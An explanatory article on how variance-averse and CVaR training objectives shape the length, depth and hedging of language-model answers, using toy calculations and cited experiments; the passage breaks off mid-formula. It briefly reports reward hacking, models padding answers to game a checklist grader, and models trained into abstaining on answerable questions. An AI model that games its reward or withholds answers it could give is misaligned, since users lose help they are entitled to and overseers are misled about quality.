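# How variance-averse training objectives affect the length and depth of language models' answers

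## How answers are rewarded in fine-tuning, and which variance can be penalised

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict existing text and then fine-tune it so that its answers suit the people who will read them. Much of this fine-tuning gives each answer a numerical reward and trains the model to raise the average reward. Some researchers instead accept a lower average in exchange for rewards that vary less, or for fewer very bad answers. Whether such variance-averse training predictably produces short, noncommittal answers depends on what varies and on what "noncommittal" means.

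Suppose a person who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The chatbot could reply in one sentence that they should ask a doctor or pharmacist. It could write a page about how drugs interact and how patients differ, without ever answering the question. Or it could answer in detail: regular use is a bad idea, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, together with lisinopril, harm the kidneys; paracetamol is the usual substitute; and a single dose is a small risk for most people with healthy kidneys, but a larger one for someone who also takes a diuretic. The detailed reply is the most useful if it is right, but it also has the most to get wrong. A developer who penalises bad outcomes might therefore end up with either the single sentence or the hedged page, since both are about equally safe.

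### From preferences to rewards

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model on good example answers. They then have it write two answers to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices. The standard method uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that raters prefer one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Under this model, raters choose an answer with a one-point lead about 73% of the time and an answer with a two-point lead about 88% of the time. Finally, developers adjust the first model to earn high scores from the reward model. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it is in effect a rule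 that gives each possible answer a probability.

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that pursues its scores too far ends up exploiting its errors, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the reward of answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the solution: each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). With β = 1, an answer that scores two points more than another gains on it by a factor of 7.4; with β = 4, by a factor of only 1.6. Answers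 that the starting model hardly ever wrote, whether very short or very long, stay rare unless their rewards are high.

Most of the relevant experiments use one of three algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares the reward of a sampled answer with the prediction of an additional network, the value network. The difference is the answer's advantage. PPO makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and it clips its updates so that no single batch changes the policy much. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no value network, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and it usually puts the KL penalty directly into the training loss, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's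 reward, and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model and, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), learns offline from fixed pairs of winning and losing answers. DPO therefore provides no new rewards whose spread could be included in the objective.

### Average, spread and tail

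Suppose a policy writes ten answers to the ibuprofen question in the detailed style, and they earn rewards of 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 2 and −4. The last answer contains a dangerous error. A second, safe policy always refers the user to a pharmacist and always earns 5. A risk-neutral objective depends only on the average reward, so the detailed policy scores higher, with an average of 6.

The mean-variance objective subtracts a multiple of the variance:

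E[R] − λ · Var(R).

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here 14.8. With λ = 0.1, the detailed policy scores 6 − 1.48 = 4.52. The safe policy scores higher because its variance is zero and it incurs no penalty. The safe policy also scores higher for any other λ above roughly 0.07.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ q_α],

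where q_α is the reward that marks off the lowest fraction α. At α = 0.2 only the two worst of the ten answers count, and the detailed policy scores (2 − 4)/2 = −1. At α = 1 every answer counts and CVaR equals the mean. In this example α has to rise to about 0.8 before the detailed policy comes out ahead again, so even fairly mild aversion to the tail favours the referral. CVaR is also harder to estimate from samples than a mean, since most of the samples drop out.

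The mean-variance score and CVaR can disagree sharply. If one of the 9s rises to 29 and nothing else changes, the mean rises to 8 but the variance rises to 62.8, so the mean-variance score falls from 4.52 to 1.72 although no answer got worse. CVaR at 0.2 stays at −1. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) also distinguishes controlling the tail from controlling overall spread, and defends the variance penalty for manufacturing, where engineers want a uniform process. Few chatbot users would mind an unexpectedly excellent answer. For harm, the tail seems the better target, and Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* because many very safe answers can offset a rare harmful one in an average.

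### Changing the rewards instead

A developer can also keep average reward as the objective but penalise failures more heavily. Multiplying every negative reward by four changes the dangerous answer's reward from −4 to −16. This lowers the detailed policy's average to 4.8, so an ordinary risk-neutral algorithm now picks the referral. Any multiplier above 3.5 is enough. This asymmetric penalty can lead to the same choice as adding a risk measure to the objective.

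*A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula that shows how an asymmetric penalty differs from CVaR. It contains a utility function u, which transforms each reward, and a weighting function w, which decides how much each outcome counts according to its rank among all outcomes. If both leave their inputs unchanged, the result is the plain average. An asymmetric penalty makes u steeper below zero, while CVaR leaves u alone and changes w so that the worst fraction α of outcomes receives all the weight. In training, an asymmetric penalty therefore applies to an answer whatever else the policy writes, but under CVaR an answer's weight depends on the policy's other answers. In the example above, the answer that earned 6 has no weight at α = 0.2 until the policy stops producing the two worse ones.

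Exponential utility connects the two approaches. With k > 0 as the degree of risk aversion, the objective is

−(1/k) · log E[e^(−kR)] ≈ E[R] − (k/2) · Var(R).

The expression inside the logarithm is an ordinary average of transformed rewards, as with an asymmetric penalty. At k = 0.2, a loss of four points from zero counts 2.2 times as much as a gain of four points. The right-hand side, however, is the mean-variance objective with λ = k/2. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026) derives the approximation and shows that it holds only when k is near zero. (The paper gives the parameter the opposite sign, so negative values mean risk aversion.) For the ten rewards above, the two sides agree to within a hundredth of a point at k = 0.02. At k = 0.2, the approximation gives 4.52 and the exact value is 3.85, because the variance doesn't reflect that the one extreme reward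 is on the bad side. The paper objects to mean-variance methods because they discard everything about the distribution beyond its mean and variance.

### What varies

The rewards considered so far come from several answers to one question. Liu and colleagues apply CVaR at this level, averaging the worst fraction of answers to each prompt and then averaging over prompts. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, also work prompt by prompt, but they use exponential utility with the risk-seeking sign because they want a model to explore more solutions to mathematical problems. Penalising this variance does not by itself favour caution. If the reward model gives each answer a fixed score, all the variance comes from the policy's random sampling, and a policy that always wrote the best answer would have none. That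 policy would maximise the mean, the mean-variance objective and CVaR at once, however long and definite the answer was. Risk aversion matters to the extent that the policy cannot reliably produce the best answer, either because the KL penalty keeps it random or because it has not learnt which of its detailed answers contains the error.

Rewards also differ between prompts, since some questions are harder or more provocative than others. Chaudhary and colleagues sample a batch of prompts, rank the model's completions for all of them together, and train on those with the lowest returns. Liu and colleagues write the objective of this earlier method as the tail of lowest returns within each prompt, but a pooled ranking selects hard prompts as well as bad answers. The variance of pooled rewards equals the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' averages. If a model always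 earns 8 on an easy question and 2 on a hard one, its variance within each prompt is zero and its pooled variance is 9. Training on the pooled tail then trains the model more on the hard question, which is different from teaching it to hedge.

A single answer can have an uncertain reward too. Developers sometimes train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests three ways of doing so: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between models. Hahami and colleagues derive all three from the exponential-utility formula, as limits or approximations. The variance penalty applies even if a policy always gives the same answer, because it depends on how much the reward models' scores differ for that answer. The estimate of this variance can be poor. Hahami and colleagues calculate that its relative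 error is about 71% with five reward models.

Disagreement among human raters looks similar in a formula but has a different cause, since raters may want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that ordinary preference learning implicitly combines their preferences by a rule equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, instead learn a mean and a standard deviation of the reward for each answer. Pairwise votes alone cannot determine both, because doubling the two together leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so they add two coarse quality labels per answer. They can then score an answer by a low quantile of its reward, such as the 10% quantile, which is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations. When they used these scores to pick the best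 of several candidate answers, lower quantiles selected answers that a stronger reward model rated more highly. They did not measure how firmly the answers committed to a position, but a firm recommendation could plausibly divide raters where a bland one would not, so this may be the kind of variance most directly connected to noncommittal wording.

An answer may also do well on some criteria and badly on others. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) points out that when developers add up several rewards, many slightly positive scores can hide a critically low one. In *RVPO*, Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) replace the average over criteria with a soft minimum, which is the exponential-utility formula applied across the criteria of one answer. For example, an answer with standardised scores of 1, 1 and −2 has the same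 average as one with 0, 0 and 0, but with k = 1 its soft minimum is about −1, while the even answer's is zero. If the low score is for completeness, this penalty pushes the policy towards a fuller answer, so variance aversion in this sense may well make answers longer.

Finally, a model may be averse to risk in the world, for instance in money or computing power it controls. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, train models to have this disposition, using exponential utility over dollars. With their coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth a certain $38, so the agent should refuse the gamble if it can have $40 for sure. Dhoot and colleagues stress that risk aversion differs from timidity, and the same agent should prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. They train the model to imitate a copy of itself whose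 instructions describe the desired character, and do not penalise the variance of training rewards. A model with these preferences could still explain at length, and in definite terms, why it turned the gamble down.

### Length, depth and commitment

Length is the number of tokens in the answer the user sees, excluding any hidden reasoning. Depth is the amount of correct, specific and relevant content, which researchers measure by counting supported claims or scoring completeness. Commitment is whether the answer takes a position that could turn out wrong. "No, take paracetamol" is short and definite but has little depth, while a page of general remarks about drug interactions is long and takes no position. A longer answer has room for more claims, and so for more errors, but it doesn't necessarily contain more of either.

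Experiments on medical questions show that longer answers are not necessarily better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines models rewarded according to a checklist that another language model applied to each answer. After training, answers were four times as long and covered more of the checklist, but they were less appropriate than the untrained model's answers, judged by physicians' criteria that were not used in training. Shortening the answers by 42% did not change their appropriateness, so padding alone does not explain the decline. A completeness score alone would have shown an improvement, so a good measure of depth must also check relevance and correctness. Fluency does not guarantee depth either. In Montero and colleagues' experiments, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on a plain average of criteria scored 43.1% for communication quality on HealthBench, a medical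 benchmark, but 12.3% for completeness.

A model commits to less when it hedges, abstains or refuses. Hedging means answering but weakening the claims with qualifications or vague wording. Abstaining means declining because the model does not know, and refusing means declining because the answer might do harm. Abstentions and refusals are often short, while hedging usually adds words. Not every qualification is a hedge. The warning that ibuprofen is riskier for somebody who also takes a diuretic is specific and could be false, so it adds depth and commitment, whereas "this may not be suitable for everyone" is true of almost any drug.

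## How the length of an answer changes its risk

A longer answer usually makes more claims, and each of them can be wrong. Whether a variance-averse objective favours brevity therefore depends on how the risks of separate claims combine. Suppose, as a toy model, that an answer makes n claims, each correct with probability 0.9. A correct claim earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points. The reward per claim then has mean 0.9 − 0.1c and variance 0.09(1 + c)². With c = 1, the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.36. With c = 4, an asymmetric penalty, the mean falls to 0.5 and the variance rises to 2.25, more than six times as much.

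These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system. The model measures length in claims rather than words. "Everyone reacts differently to medicines" is hardly a claim, so it adds no reward and no variance. When the calculations below favour few claims, a one-line reply and a page of generalities fit the result equally well.

### A score that adds up over claims

Suppose first that an answer's reward is the sum over its claims and that errors are independent. The mean and the variance then both grow in proportion to n, so the mean-variance objective is

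n · (m − λv),

where m and v are the mean and variance for one claim. The expression in brackets does not depend on n. If it is positive, every further claim improves the score, and if it is negative, the best answer makes no claims. The switch comes at λ = m/v, which is 2.22 for c = 1 and 0.22 for c = 4. At c = 4, variance weights of 0.05 and 0.2 both lead to the longest possible answer, and a weight of 0.25 leads to silence. Exponential utility is just as abrupt. At c = 4 it switches at a risk aversion of k ≈ 0.30, although the mean-variance approximation would suggest 0.44, because the exact formula gives the rare large loss more weight.

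Other kinds of risk aversion give less extreme results. *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion* (Whelan, 2024) studies the same problem in economics, using repeated bets and people who mind a given bet less as they get richer. In one example, someone with a wealth of 1,719 can take several bets, each with an even chance of winning 110 or losing 100. They would rather take twelve bets than none, but would prefer to take six. A developer who applied a similarly curved utility function to an answer's total score could therefore get answers of medium length even if errors were independent.

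### Claims that differ in reliability

The claims that a model adds to fill a longer answer tend to be less reliable than the rest. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and checked each fact against Wikipedia and Google. About 94.5% of the facts were correct in biographies of 100 words, 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. This seems to happen mainly because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. In the same study, accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points lower when the model wrote 400 words about one part of a person's life than when it wrote 200 words about each of two parts.

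If claims differ, the mean-variance objective sets a cut-off. A claim that is correct with probability p is worth adding when

p − (1 − p)c − λ(1 + c)² · p(1 − p) > 0.

With c = 4, a risk-neutral objective (λ = 0) keeps every claim that is more than 80% likely to be correct. A variance weight of 0.1 raises the cut-off to 86%, and a weight of 0.25 raises it to 91%. If we treat the 500-word biography as a 100-word biography with additions, and assume its facts are spread evenly, the facts after the first 100 words are about 89 or 90% accurate. A weight of 0.1 would keep them all, while a weight of 0.25 would end the biography at about 100 words. With c = 1, a weight of 0.25 puts the cut-off at only 62%, and the objective would keep every fact. So variance aversion can shorten answers gradually even when errors are independent, but mainly when the penalty for errors is heavy.

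This cut-off is a version of selective prediction, an older branch of machine learning that studies classifiers that may decline to classify. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the field's two standard measures to language models: coverage, the share of questions that a model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Comparing models requires both measures. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right has a lower risk than one that answers 80% and gets 90% of them right, but the second might do equally well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

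*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applies the idea to single claims and adds the option of making a claim vaguer, which the toy model lacks. The method splits an answer into claims, asks the model how confident it is in each, and replaces doubtful claims with less specific ones that pass a confidence threshold. If the model is unsure that Amelia Earhart was born on 24 July 1897, it can give only the month or the year. Across five models and two benchmarks, this improved the trade-off between errors and retained information by up to 36% on the standard summary measure, compared with deleting the doubtful claims.

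In the toy model, making a claim vaguer can reduce variance without shortening the answer. Suppose the model can replace a claim that is 90% reliable with a vaguer one that is 99% reliable, and an error still loses 4 points. A risk-neutral objective favours the vaguer claim if it earns at least 0.55 points when correct, against 1 point for the specific claim. With a variance weight of 0.1, 0.34 points are enough. If graders give vague statements that much credit, a variance penalty may well produce vaguer answers before it produces shorter ones. Goren and colleagues edited finished answers rather than training a model with such a penalty, so their results show that vaguer claims can be valuable, but not that training would teach a model to make them.

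### Errors that occur together

Errors may not be independent. A model that has confused two people with the same name will get many facts about them wrong. If any two claims in an answer have correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

v · n · (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average reward still grows in proportion to n, but part of the variance now grows with n². Beyond some length the extra variance outweighs the extra reward, so the best length can lie between an empty answer and the maximum. For ρ = 0.05, the best length is as follows:

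| Variance weight λ | Best number of claims, c = 4 | Best number of claims, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35 | 435 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 213 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 102 |

Here stronger variance aversion gradually shortens the answer, but the penalty for errors matters at least as much. With c = 1, the best answer at a weight of 0.2 still makes about a hundred claims, which is a lot for a chatbot.

Modest differences between topics are enough to cause a correlation of 0.05. If a model got 97% of its claims right on half of all topics and 83% on the other half, the correlation between claims about the same topic would be about 0.05. Zhao and colleagues marked each fact in a biography as correct or wrong and found that neighbouring errors had a correlation of about 0.1, while errors further apart had almost none. Correlation only between neighbours raises the variance by about a fifth but leaves it nearly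 proportional to n, so it does not create a best length. However, they compared each error with the average for the same biography, which removes the differences between well-known and obscure people that would make a whole answer good or bad.

They also tested directly whether one error causes others by putting false details into the first sentence of a biography and letting the model continue. The second sentence was only half a point less accurate than before, and the later text as a whole was slightly more accurate. Any strong correlation in biographies therefore probably comes from the topic and not from errors that spread through the text.

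The effect on length therefore depends on whether the developer measures variance across prompts or within each one. If the developer pools rewards from many prompts, differences between topics count as variance and can produce lengths like those in the table. If the developer computes variance separately for each prompt, the topic is fixed and mostly the independent part of the variance remains. The objective then applies a cut-off to each question, and a model that can recognise obscure topics would shorten its answers only on those topics.

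### Only the worst answers count

CVaR gives a different pattern. For a normal distribution it has a simple formula, which *New Bayesian method for estimation of Value at Risk* (2023) states for financial losses. Applied to rewards at a risk level of 5%, it is the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations. For independent claims with c = 4, this gives

CVaR ≈ 0.5n − 3.09√n.

The square root grows quickly at first and slowly later, so an answer of medium length scores worst. Ten claims score −4.8, which is close to the minimum, and an answer needs at least 39 claims to beat silence. A model limited to thirty claims would therefore say nothing, and one allowed a hundred would make all hundred. With c = 1, an exact calculation gives a break-even point of only five claims.

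The normal approximation understates the risk because large losses are more common than it assumes. An exact calculation for c = 4 gives −6.5 for ten claims and moves the break-even point from 39 claims to 45. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) derives formulas for several skewed distributions, which may describe rare but serious errors better than the normal curve.

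The preference for many claims over one resembles that of a colleague whom Samuelson describes in *Risk and Uncertainty*, first published in 1963. The colleague refused Samuelson's offer of an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but would have accepted a hundred such bets because a loss over the whole series was so unlikely. Samuelson called this a fallacy. He proved that a person who maximises expected utility, and who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that the series could lead to, must refuse the series too. CVaR is not an expected utility, so it can rank bets as the colleague did. One claim has a CVaR of −4, while fifty independent claims have a positive CVaR.

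Later economists disagree about how general Samuelson's point is. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argues that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual", even if each bet is unacceptable alone. Whelan replies that Ross's conditions exclude the standard assumption that people mind risks less as they get richer. Under that assumption, a person generally needs more wealth to accept a longer series. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 2 needs a wealth of 401 to accept one bet with an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100, but 1,103 to accept eleven such bets. So whether long answers recover depends on the risk measure.

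This result also depends on the claims being independent. With a correlation of 0.05 and the same normal approximation, the standard deviation of a long answer's total score grows almost in proportion to its length, and each further claim eventually lowers CVaR by about 0.19. Giving no answer then has a higher CVaR than an answer of any length. Any correlation above about 0.026 has this effect, because errors don't average out, even over a hundred claims, if all the claims depend on whether the model knows the topic.

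### A score that averages over claims

Some graders score the share of claims that are correct, as Zhao and colleagues did. In the toy model, this reward has a mean of 0.9 at every length and a variance of 0.09/n for an answer with n independent claims. The variance is 0.09 for one claim and 0.009 for ten, so any degree of variance aversion favours the longer answer.

Samuelson's essay explains why adding and averaging affect risk differently. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles its largest possible loss. If the company doubles its number of owners too, each owner faces less risk because each holds a smaller share of the risk on every ship. Summing rewards is like insuring more ships, while averaging them is like also dividing those ships among more owners.

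Correlation between errors limits the benefit. At ρ = 0.05, the variance of the share of correct claims never falls below 0.0045, which twenty independent claims would reach. Accuracy also declines with length, which favors shorter answers. If we assume for illustration that GPT-4o's biographies contain 15 claims per hundred words, going from 100 to 500 words lowers the expected share by 0.04 and the variance by only 0.0023, so the mean-variance objective scores the short biography higher unless λ exceeds about 17. CVaR at 5% is slightly higher for the long biography if errors are independent (0.835 against 0.824), but higher for the short one if their correlation is 0.05 (0.787 against 0.754). A risk-neutral objective would also score the short biography higher here, so a developer who saw answers shrink under a variance-averse reward could not conclude that variance aversion was the cause.

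### One harm that outweighs the rest

For safety, a developer may care more about whether an answer does any harm than about how many errors it contains. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of doing harm, the chance that an answer contains at least one harmful claim is 9.6% for 10 claims, 39.5% for 50 and 63.4% for 100. Suppose the first harm subtracts 100 points, further harms subtract nothing, and each claim otherwise adds 0.5 points on average. A 10-claim answer then averages −4.6 points and a 50-claim answer −14.5, so even under a risk-neutral objective, giving no answer scores higher than either.

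However, this penalty does not always lead to moderation. The hundredth claim has only a 0.37% chance of being the first harmful one, so it adds an average of 0.37 points to the penalty and is worth including in an answer that already has 99. An answer of 160 claims or more scores higher on average than no answer. More realistically, the first claim answers the question and is worth much more than the others. If it is worth 5 points, the best answer is that one claim, unless the model can write about 160 claims. In the one-claim case, the penalty produces a short but definite reply even without variance aversion.

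The result is smoother if a harm also cancels everything good in the answer. *The Monotone Case Approach* (2017), a paper on optimal stopping, covers the equivalent "burglar's problem", in which a burglar gains something from each burglary but loses the whole haul when caught. The expected change from one more burglary depends on the haul so far, the average gain a and the chance p of escaping. The burglar should stop once the haul reaches a · p/(1 − p). If each claim in an answer is worth one point, the answer should stop at 99 claims when each claim has a 1% risk of harm, and at 19 when the risk is 5%. An additional penalty of 50 points for a harm lowers the 99 to 49. With constant gains and risks, the best length is the same for a chatbot, even though it does not learn while writing whether a claim has done harm.

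### The reward for a safe reply

So far, giving no answer has scored zero. A real chatbot has to write something, and its safest option is a stock reply such as "I don't know" or "ask your pharmacist". If the grader always gives this reply the same reward s, the reward has no variance, and a substantive answer must score more than s to be preferred. In the example with correlated errors, c = 4 and a variance weight of 0.1, the best substantive answer makes 13 claims and scores 1.8, so a stock reply scoring 2 would replace it. At a weight of 0.2, the best substantive answer scores only 0.055, so a stock reply scoring 0.06 would replace it.

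The reward for the stock reply can also take the place of variance aversion. Suppose a question has one correct answer, and a model earns 1 for giving it, −1 for a wrong answer and s for the stock reply. If the model has a chance p of being right and is risk-neutral, it should answer when 2p − 1 > s, or equivalently when p exceeds (1 + s)/2. *TIAR* (2026) notes that the common choice s = 0 implies a cut-off of 50%. A variance weight of 0.5 raises the cut-off to 71%, and so does setting s to 0.41 with no variance penalty. *TIAR* proposes setting s to 1 − 2p, using the model's measured success rate on each question as p. This keeps the cut-off at 50% but doubles the difference in expected reward between answering and giving the stock reply.

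At the opposite extreme, some benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Guessing then never lowers a model's score, however unlikely the guess is to be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions instead state how confident a model must be before it answers.

The same comparison can apply while the model is still writing. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Knowing When to Quit* that it is better to give up on a solution whenever its expected value falls below the reward for abstaining, provided one knows that value. They estimated it from the model's internal activity. On hard mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 got 16% right without abstaining. When it abstained on 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the earlier methods. Stopping this way discards the answer, so it produces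 abstentions rather than concise answers.

Several experiments varied the reward for abstaining without any explicit variance penalty. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, with rewards of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. As they raised the reward for "I don't know" from −0.25 to 0, having started at −0.5 and ending at 0.3, Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78%; at the lowest and highest rewards it was 0% and 100%. The simple rule predicts this jump because the cut-off for answering rises from 37.5% to 50%, passing the 47% that Granite originally got right when it had to answer. Qwen, which originally got 67.5% right, abstained on 0%, 6.5%, 16% and 41% of questions as the reward rose. The test had only about 100 questions, so the smaller differences mean little.

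Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, fixed the reward for "I don't know" at 0 and varied the penalty for wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Their model got 70% right before training, which puts the break-even penalty at 0.70/0.30, or 2.34. This comparison dates back to Chow's 1970 rule for classifiers that may abstain. Below the break-even penalty, the model abstained on 1 to 3% of problems, about as often as before training. At four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training, although a correct rule for each question would have kept those answers.

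At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, by contrast, the model still answered 94% of problems. Its accuracy had risen during training past 75%, the level above which answering has a higher expected reward than not answering. Initial accuracy therefore does not determine whether a model will stop answering, because the model may learn to answer accurately first.

The reward for abstaining can also give much coarser control than the theory suggests. Zhang and colleagues trained models on factual questions with the same 1 and −1 for right and wrong answers. When abstentions also received −1, the models answered almost everything. Raising the reward for abstaining to −0.9 cut coverage abruptly, although in theory a model should then abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%. Between −0.5 and 0.5, where the cut-off moves from 25% to 75%, coverage changed by less than five points in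 eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. If the runs used GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, that may be part of the reason, because in a group with only errors and abstentions, a reward difference of 0.1 then has the same effect as a difference of 1.

A model also has to produce the stock reply before training can reinforce it. On open-ended mathematics, Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" at first, and reinforcement learning alone, with a reward of −0.25, left its abstention rate at 0%. After Jha and colleagues used examples to teach it to abstain, training with the same reward led to 81% abstentions and only 9% correct answers.

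A developer can discourage a model from abstaining with a stock reply by penalising it for doing so on answerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tests this with a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Without the penalty, the model handled unanswerable questions best, but its accuracy on answerable ones dropped sharply. With a penalty of 1 point, it answered more of the answerable questions correctly than with 0.5, and it still recognised unanswerable ones well.

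## What mean-variance and CVaR agents learn in reinforcement learning

The calculations so far compare finished policies, but a training algorithm has to find a policy step by step and may never reach the best one. Researchers have mostly studied this problem with agents in mazes and simulated machines. An episode is one attempt at a task, such as a maze, and the return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects during it. For a language model, one answer is an episode and its total reward is the return.

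Risk-averse agents sometimes do nothing useful. They never reach the goal, or they stay near the start. One possible cause is that the optimiser has failed to find a better policy, which is the case if another policy scores higher under the same objective. Another is that inaction does score highest under the objective. This can happen without risk aversion, because if every step has a negative reward, stopping early can have the highest average return. If inaction has the highest average return as well, the cause is the rewards and not risk aversion.

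### How a variance penalty weights each episode

Most of these agents learn by policy gradient. The algorithm runs a batch of episodes with the current policy and then makes the actions in each episode more or less probable in proportion to a weight. For a risk-neutral agent the weight is the return R, usually minus a baseline. A variance penalty adds a second term, which Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, set out. Because the variance is E[R²] − (E[R])², its gradient is

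∇Var(R) = E[R² · g] − 2 · E[R] · E[R · g],

where g is the change in the policy's parameters that would make an episode's actions more probable. Combining this with the gradient of the mean gives each episode a weight of

R − λ(R − E[R])²,

apart from a constant that has no effect on average. The weight rises with the return only up to 1/(2λ) points above the average, and then it falls. Take the ten ibuprofen answers again, with the best one raised from 9 to 29 so that the average is 8. At λ = 0.1 the excellent answer gets a weight of 29 − 44.1 = −15.1. An ordinary answer that earned 8 gets a weight of 8. Training would therefore make the best answer less probable, almost as strongly as the dangerous one, whose weight is −18.4.

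This gradient is also hard to estimate. Its last term multiplies two averages, and estimating both from the same episodes correlates their errors and biases the result. The usual solution is double sampling, which uses one set of episodes to estimate E[R] and a separate set to estimate E[R · g]. The squared returns add noise, since a single return of 100 contributes 10,000 to the first term. Finding the best policy for this objective is NP-hard in general, so an efficient exact method probably does not exist.

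### Reward scale and the Gini deviation

A developer cannot simply shrink the rewards to reduce the noise, because doing so may change which policy is best. Dividing every reward by ten divides the mean by ten but the variance by a hundred, so the same λ penalises variance only a tenth as much relative to the mean.

Luo and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem in a small maze. The agent lost one point per step, except at one cell on the short route, where the reward was −15, −1 or 13 at random, with an average of −1. A slightly longer route avoided that cell, so its return had no variance. A mean-variance agent that used double sampling performed well when the reward for reaching the goal was 20 points. When the researchers raised that reward to 40, the agent no longer reached the goal, even though the safe route still had no variance and now had a higher return. Doing nothing would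 not have scored higher than taking the safe route, so the optimiser was at fault.

A different method, mean-variance policy iteration, failed for another reason. It penalises the variance of rewards at single steps instead of the variance of the total, by replacing each reward r with

r − λr² + 2λry,

where y is the average reward per step under the current policy. At λ = 0.2 and early in training, this turns a goal reward of 20 into about −61. That is bad, but wandering until the 100-step limit is worse, so the agent still heads for the goal. A goal reward of 40 becomes −281.5, and the agent now does best by staying away. The modified objective really does favour inaction in this case, because it treats a large reward as a risk even when the agent is certain to get it. A grader of text that penalised differences between the scores of individual sentences would have the same flaw: the one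 sentence that answered the question would count against the answer.

As a substitute for the variance, the paper proposes the Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between two independent returns:

D(R) = ½ · E|R₁ − R₂|.

The variance is half the average *squared* difference. For the original ten ibuprofen answers, the Gini deviation is 1.8. Raising one 9 to 29 doubles it to 3.6, whereas the variance more than quadruples. Doubling all rewards doubles both the mean and the Gini deviation, so the same λ sets the same trade-off between them when the reward scale changes.

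Subtracting λ times the Gini deviation, D(R), from the mean is equivalent to weighting returns by rank, from 1 + λ for the worst down to 1 − λ for the best. If λ is at most 1, no weight is negative, so a better answer can never lower the score. At λ = 1, the change from 9 to 29 raises the score from 4.2 to 4.4, whereas it lowered the mean-variance score. The Gini deviation also makes training more stable. However, the safe reply, a referral to a pharmacist that always earns 5, still scores higher than the original detailed policy for any λ above 0.56.

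To train the Gini agent, the algorithm sorts a batch of episodes by return and calculates the weights from the gaps between neighbouring returns, without squaring any returns. In the maze, the agent learned the safe route with either goal reward. In a simulated moon landing, a successful landing earned 100 points, and landing on the right half of the ground added random noise to the reward, with a standard deviation of 90. Four variance-based methods failed to learn a reasonable policy, including one that learned to land and then lost the ability. The Gini agent earned about as much as a risk-neutral agent and landed on the left more often. In two further tests, the noise faded as a simulated robot moved forward, so the cautious choice was to go as far as possible, and only the Gini agent clearly tended to do so.

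### CVaR learns from the worst episodes

The standard CVaR policy gradient begins with a batch of N episodes. The algorithm sorts them by return, finds the return q that marks off the worst fraction α, and discards every episode above q. Each remaining episode gets the weight R − q. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, write the estimated gradient, for episodes that come from the ordinary training conditions, as

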